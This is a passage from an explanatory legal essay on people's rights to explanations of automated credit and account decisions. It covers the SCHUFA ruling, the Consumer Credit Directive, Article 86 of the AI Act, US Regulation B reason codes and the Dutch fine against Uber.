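A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only provided information and that its clients made the decisions.

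Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases in which the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that if a score plays a "determining role" in this way, calculating it is already a decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency would say that it hadn't made a decision, and the bank, which had, wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

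The ruling closes that gap, but the information is still split between the agency that calculates a score and the bank that uses it. Suppose an agency runs the loan network and sells the score of 0.5 to a bank that approves applicants who score at least 1. The agency can explain how it calculated 0.5, and that €5,000 more income would have raised the score to 1. Only the bank can say whether 1 would have been enough. At another bank, with a threshold of 0, the same applicant would have got the loan. Explaining what would have changed the result therefore requires both the agency's formula and the bank's threshold.

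Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people ask for a human to intervene, state their view and contest the decision. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a German law on scoring provided a valid exception.

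That law also let companies use a score for decisions about contracts only if a scientifically recognised statistical method showed that the data behind it were relevant to the behaviour it predicted. They could not calculate the score from addresses alone. An agency could meet the first requirement with records of past borrowers, even if it couldn't explain any individual score. That requirement made agencies justify their method, and it protected people who never asked for an explanation.

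### Two newer European laws

The SCHUFA ruling does not cover lenders whose staff give real weight to evidence other than the score. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers many of them, because its Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness check involves any automated processing of personal data. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that this condition is much easier to meet than the GDPR's. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. They can also state their view and have the lender review the refusal.

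The directive also restricts the information lenders may use. They must use relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and only as much as the loan makes necessary. According to a summary by the European Parliament, social networks don't count as an external source of such information. An applicant who was told that their online friends had lowered their score would have grounds for a complaint.

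A directive has to become national law before consumers can rely on it fully. The deadline for adopting the national rules was 20 November 2025, and the rules apply from 20 November 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2023/2225*, 2023). Seven weeks before they were due to apply, the European Commission was still calling on Cyprus and 15 other countries to transpose the directive fully (Kostaki, Cyprus News Agency, 2026). A refused borrower's rights may therefore still depend on where they live.

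Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right for people affected by systems the Act classes as high-risk. They can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if the system did not decide alone, so a job applicant could use it against an employer whose recruiter had read the application but relied on a score.

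It is less clear what Article 86 adds for borrowers, because the article applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, where the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence. Sovrano and colleagues list credit scoring among the high-risk systems whose users must give such explanations, but don't discuss this exception. This difference probably matters little for an ordinary consumer loan, since the directive requires at least as much as Article 86.

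It is also unclear when the right takes effect. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act. The FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment postponed the requirements for the high-risk systems in question from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on paper the right already applies. However, the postponed parts include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

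### The American list of reasons

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have entitled applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. This holds whether a person or a computer made the decision. A lender can't say only that the applicant failed to reach the passing score.

The American duty is modest in another respect. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. "Length of employment" can be a sufficient reason, though the applicant can't learn from it how much longer they would have had to work. The sentence about four more months, which the CJEU's approach favours, is more useful to someone who wants to apply again.

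The commentary also suggests how a lender that uses a scoring system can find the reasons for a refusal. The lender calculates the average points for each factor among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. The principal reasons are the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below these averages. The lender may instead use the averages of all applicants, or any other method that produces substantially similar results.

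Here is the method applied to the linear points table, with invented averages. The pass mark is 4:

| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant (4, 1, 1) | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of those who just passed | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average of all applicants | 4 | −2 | 3 | 5 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant scores below average only on debt, so the lender gives debt as the reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant scores below average only on years in the job. Either reason would comply with the commentary. The lender can choose between two true reasons for the same refusal, just as it can with SHAP by choosing the comparison. But with either comparison, anyone can do the subtraction, and the differences add up to exactly the gap between the totals.

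This works because a points table gives each factor its own points. The loan network's hidden units mix the inputs, so no number in it is "the points for debt". Before the bank can rank the factors, it has to decide how to divide the difference between two scores among them. Shapley values are one way to do this, but they add a step that the commentary's simpler method doesn't need.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, told lenders in a circular that they couldn't excuse missing or vague reasons by saying their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. It also warned that methods which explain a model by approximating it may be inaccurate, and that lenders might be unable to check this when the model is hard to interpret. The circular only gives the bureau's reading of the law. The duty to state specific reasons comes from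 the act and the regulation, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew the circular.

On this reading, a bank that can't state the considerations behind a refusal shouldn't use the model to refuse people. But the law requires so little detail that a bank can comply by naming a few inputs, and the standard methods give different answers about which inputs to name.

### A decision anyone could explain

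Organisations can also break the law with a rule that everyone understands. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints by 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when passengers' ratings were too low, and permanently closed accounts if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive.

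A rule that closes drivers' accounts for persistently low ratings can be explained without a SHAP table. Suppose the rule closes any account that averages below 4.7 stars. A driver with 90 five-star ratings and ten one-star ratings averages 4.6 and can see why the account was closed. But five of the ten low ratings may have come from passengers who were angry about a traffic jam, and without those five the average would be about 4.79. The driver can fully explain the decision and still have a good objection to it, and somebody has to hear that objection.

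The authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions. Even a complete explanation of the decision rule would not have remedied the first violation, because the decisions would still have lacked human judgment.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. In a statement in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". It said its current procedures include human reviews and let drivers appeal.

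### Does the applicant also have a right to a justification?

Górski thinks that even a correct technical explanation can fail to fulfil the law's purpose. Most explanation methods were made to help developers find faults in a model. Researchers showed lawyers texts in which SHAP, LIME and a similar method had marked the influential passages, and the lawyers weren't sure how to interpret them. If a bank sends such output to a borrower, it formally complies with the rules, but the borrower still can't protect their interests, a situation Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

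Górski bases his alternative on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody reached a conclusion and the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and argue from them to the result, but isn't expected to report what their neurons were doing or what mood they were in when they decided the case. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a refusal simply by citing a score. The bank should give the applicant the relevant facts, the applicable legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them with the refusal.

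CK's case supports the first half of this argument. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about "equal weighting" gave her nothing she could use, but the city of Vienna accepted it as compliance. The CJEU agrees with Górski that a formula isn't enough and that people need to be able to contest the result. But his criticism applies better to tables of weights than to counterfactuals, which he also counts as technical methods, because people can understand "four more months in the job" without mathematics.

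The judgment gives less support to the second half. "The procedure and principles actually applied" and the reasons that led to the decision describe what produced it. The CJEU never says that the company must persuade CK that the refusal was right. Górski can point to official guidelines on the GDPR, which recommend telling people why the categories of data are relevant and why the profile matters for the decision. This would give them part of a justification. The CJEU cites the same guidelines, but for the point that companies should find simple ways to tell people the rationale or the criteria behind a decision.

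A justification could also conflict with the judgment if it replaced an explanation. The bank could write to the applicant (4, 1, 1) that its legal duty to lend responsibly required it to refuse someone with so much debt. The letter would have the form Górski wants, but the bank doesn't apply this principle, since it approved (4, 1, 3). Górski wants the justification in addition to the technical explanation, which avoids this problem as long as the two have to agree.

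That condition matters because he suggests that large language models could write the justifications from the facts of the case and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented claims. He admits that the results might only seem convincing. A program that can write a plausible argument for any refusal would let banks satisfy the law in form only, and applicants would find a made-up justification harder to recognise as inadequate than a table of numbers.

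European law does require justifications, but mostly through rules other than the right to an explanation. The GDPR makes companies responsible for showing that they process personal data lawfully, fairly and accurately. The Consumer Credit Directive requires relevant information, and the German law in the SCHUFA case required statistical proof of relevance. A regulator can enforce such rules without waiting for an applicant to complain. If the bank had no evidence that time in the job is related to repayment, it could break these rules even if its letter to the applicant (4, 1, 1) explained the refusal perfectly.
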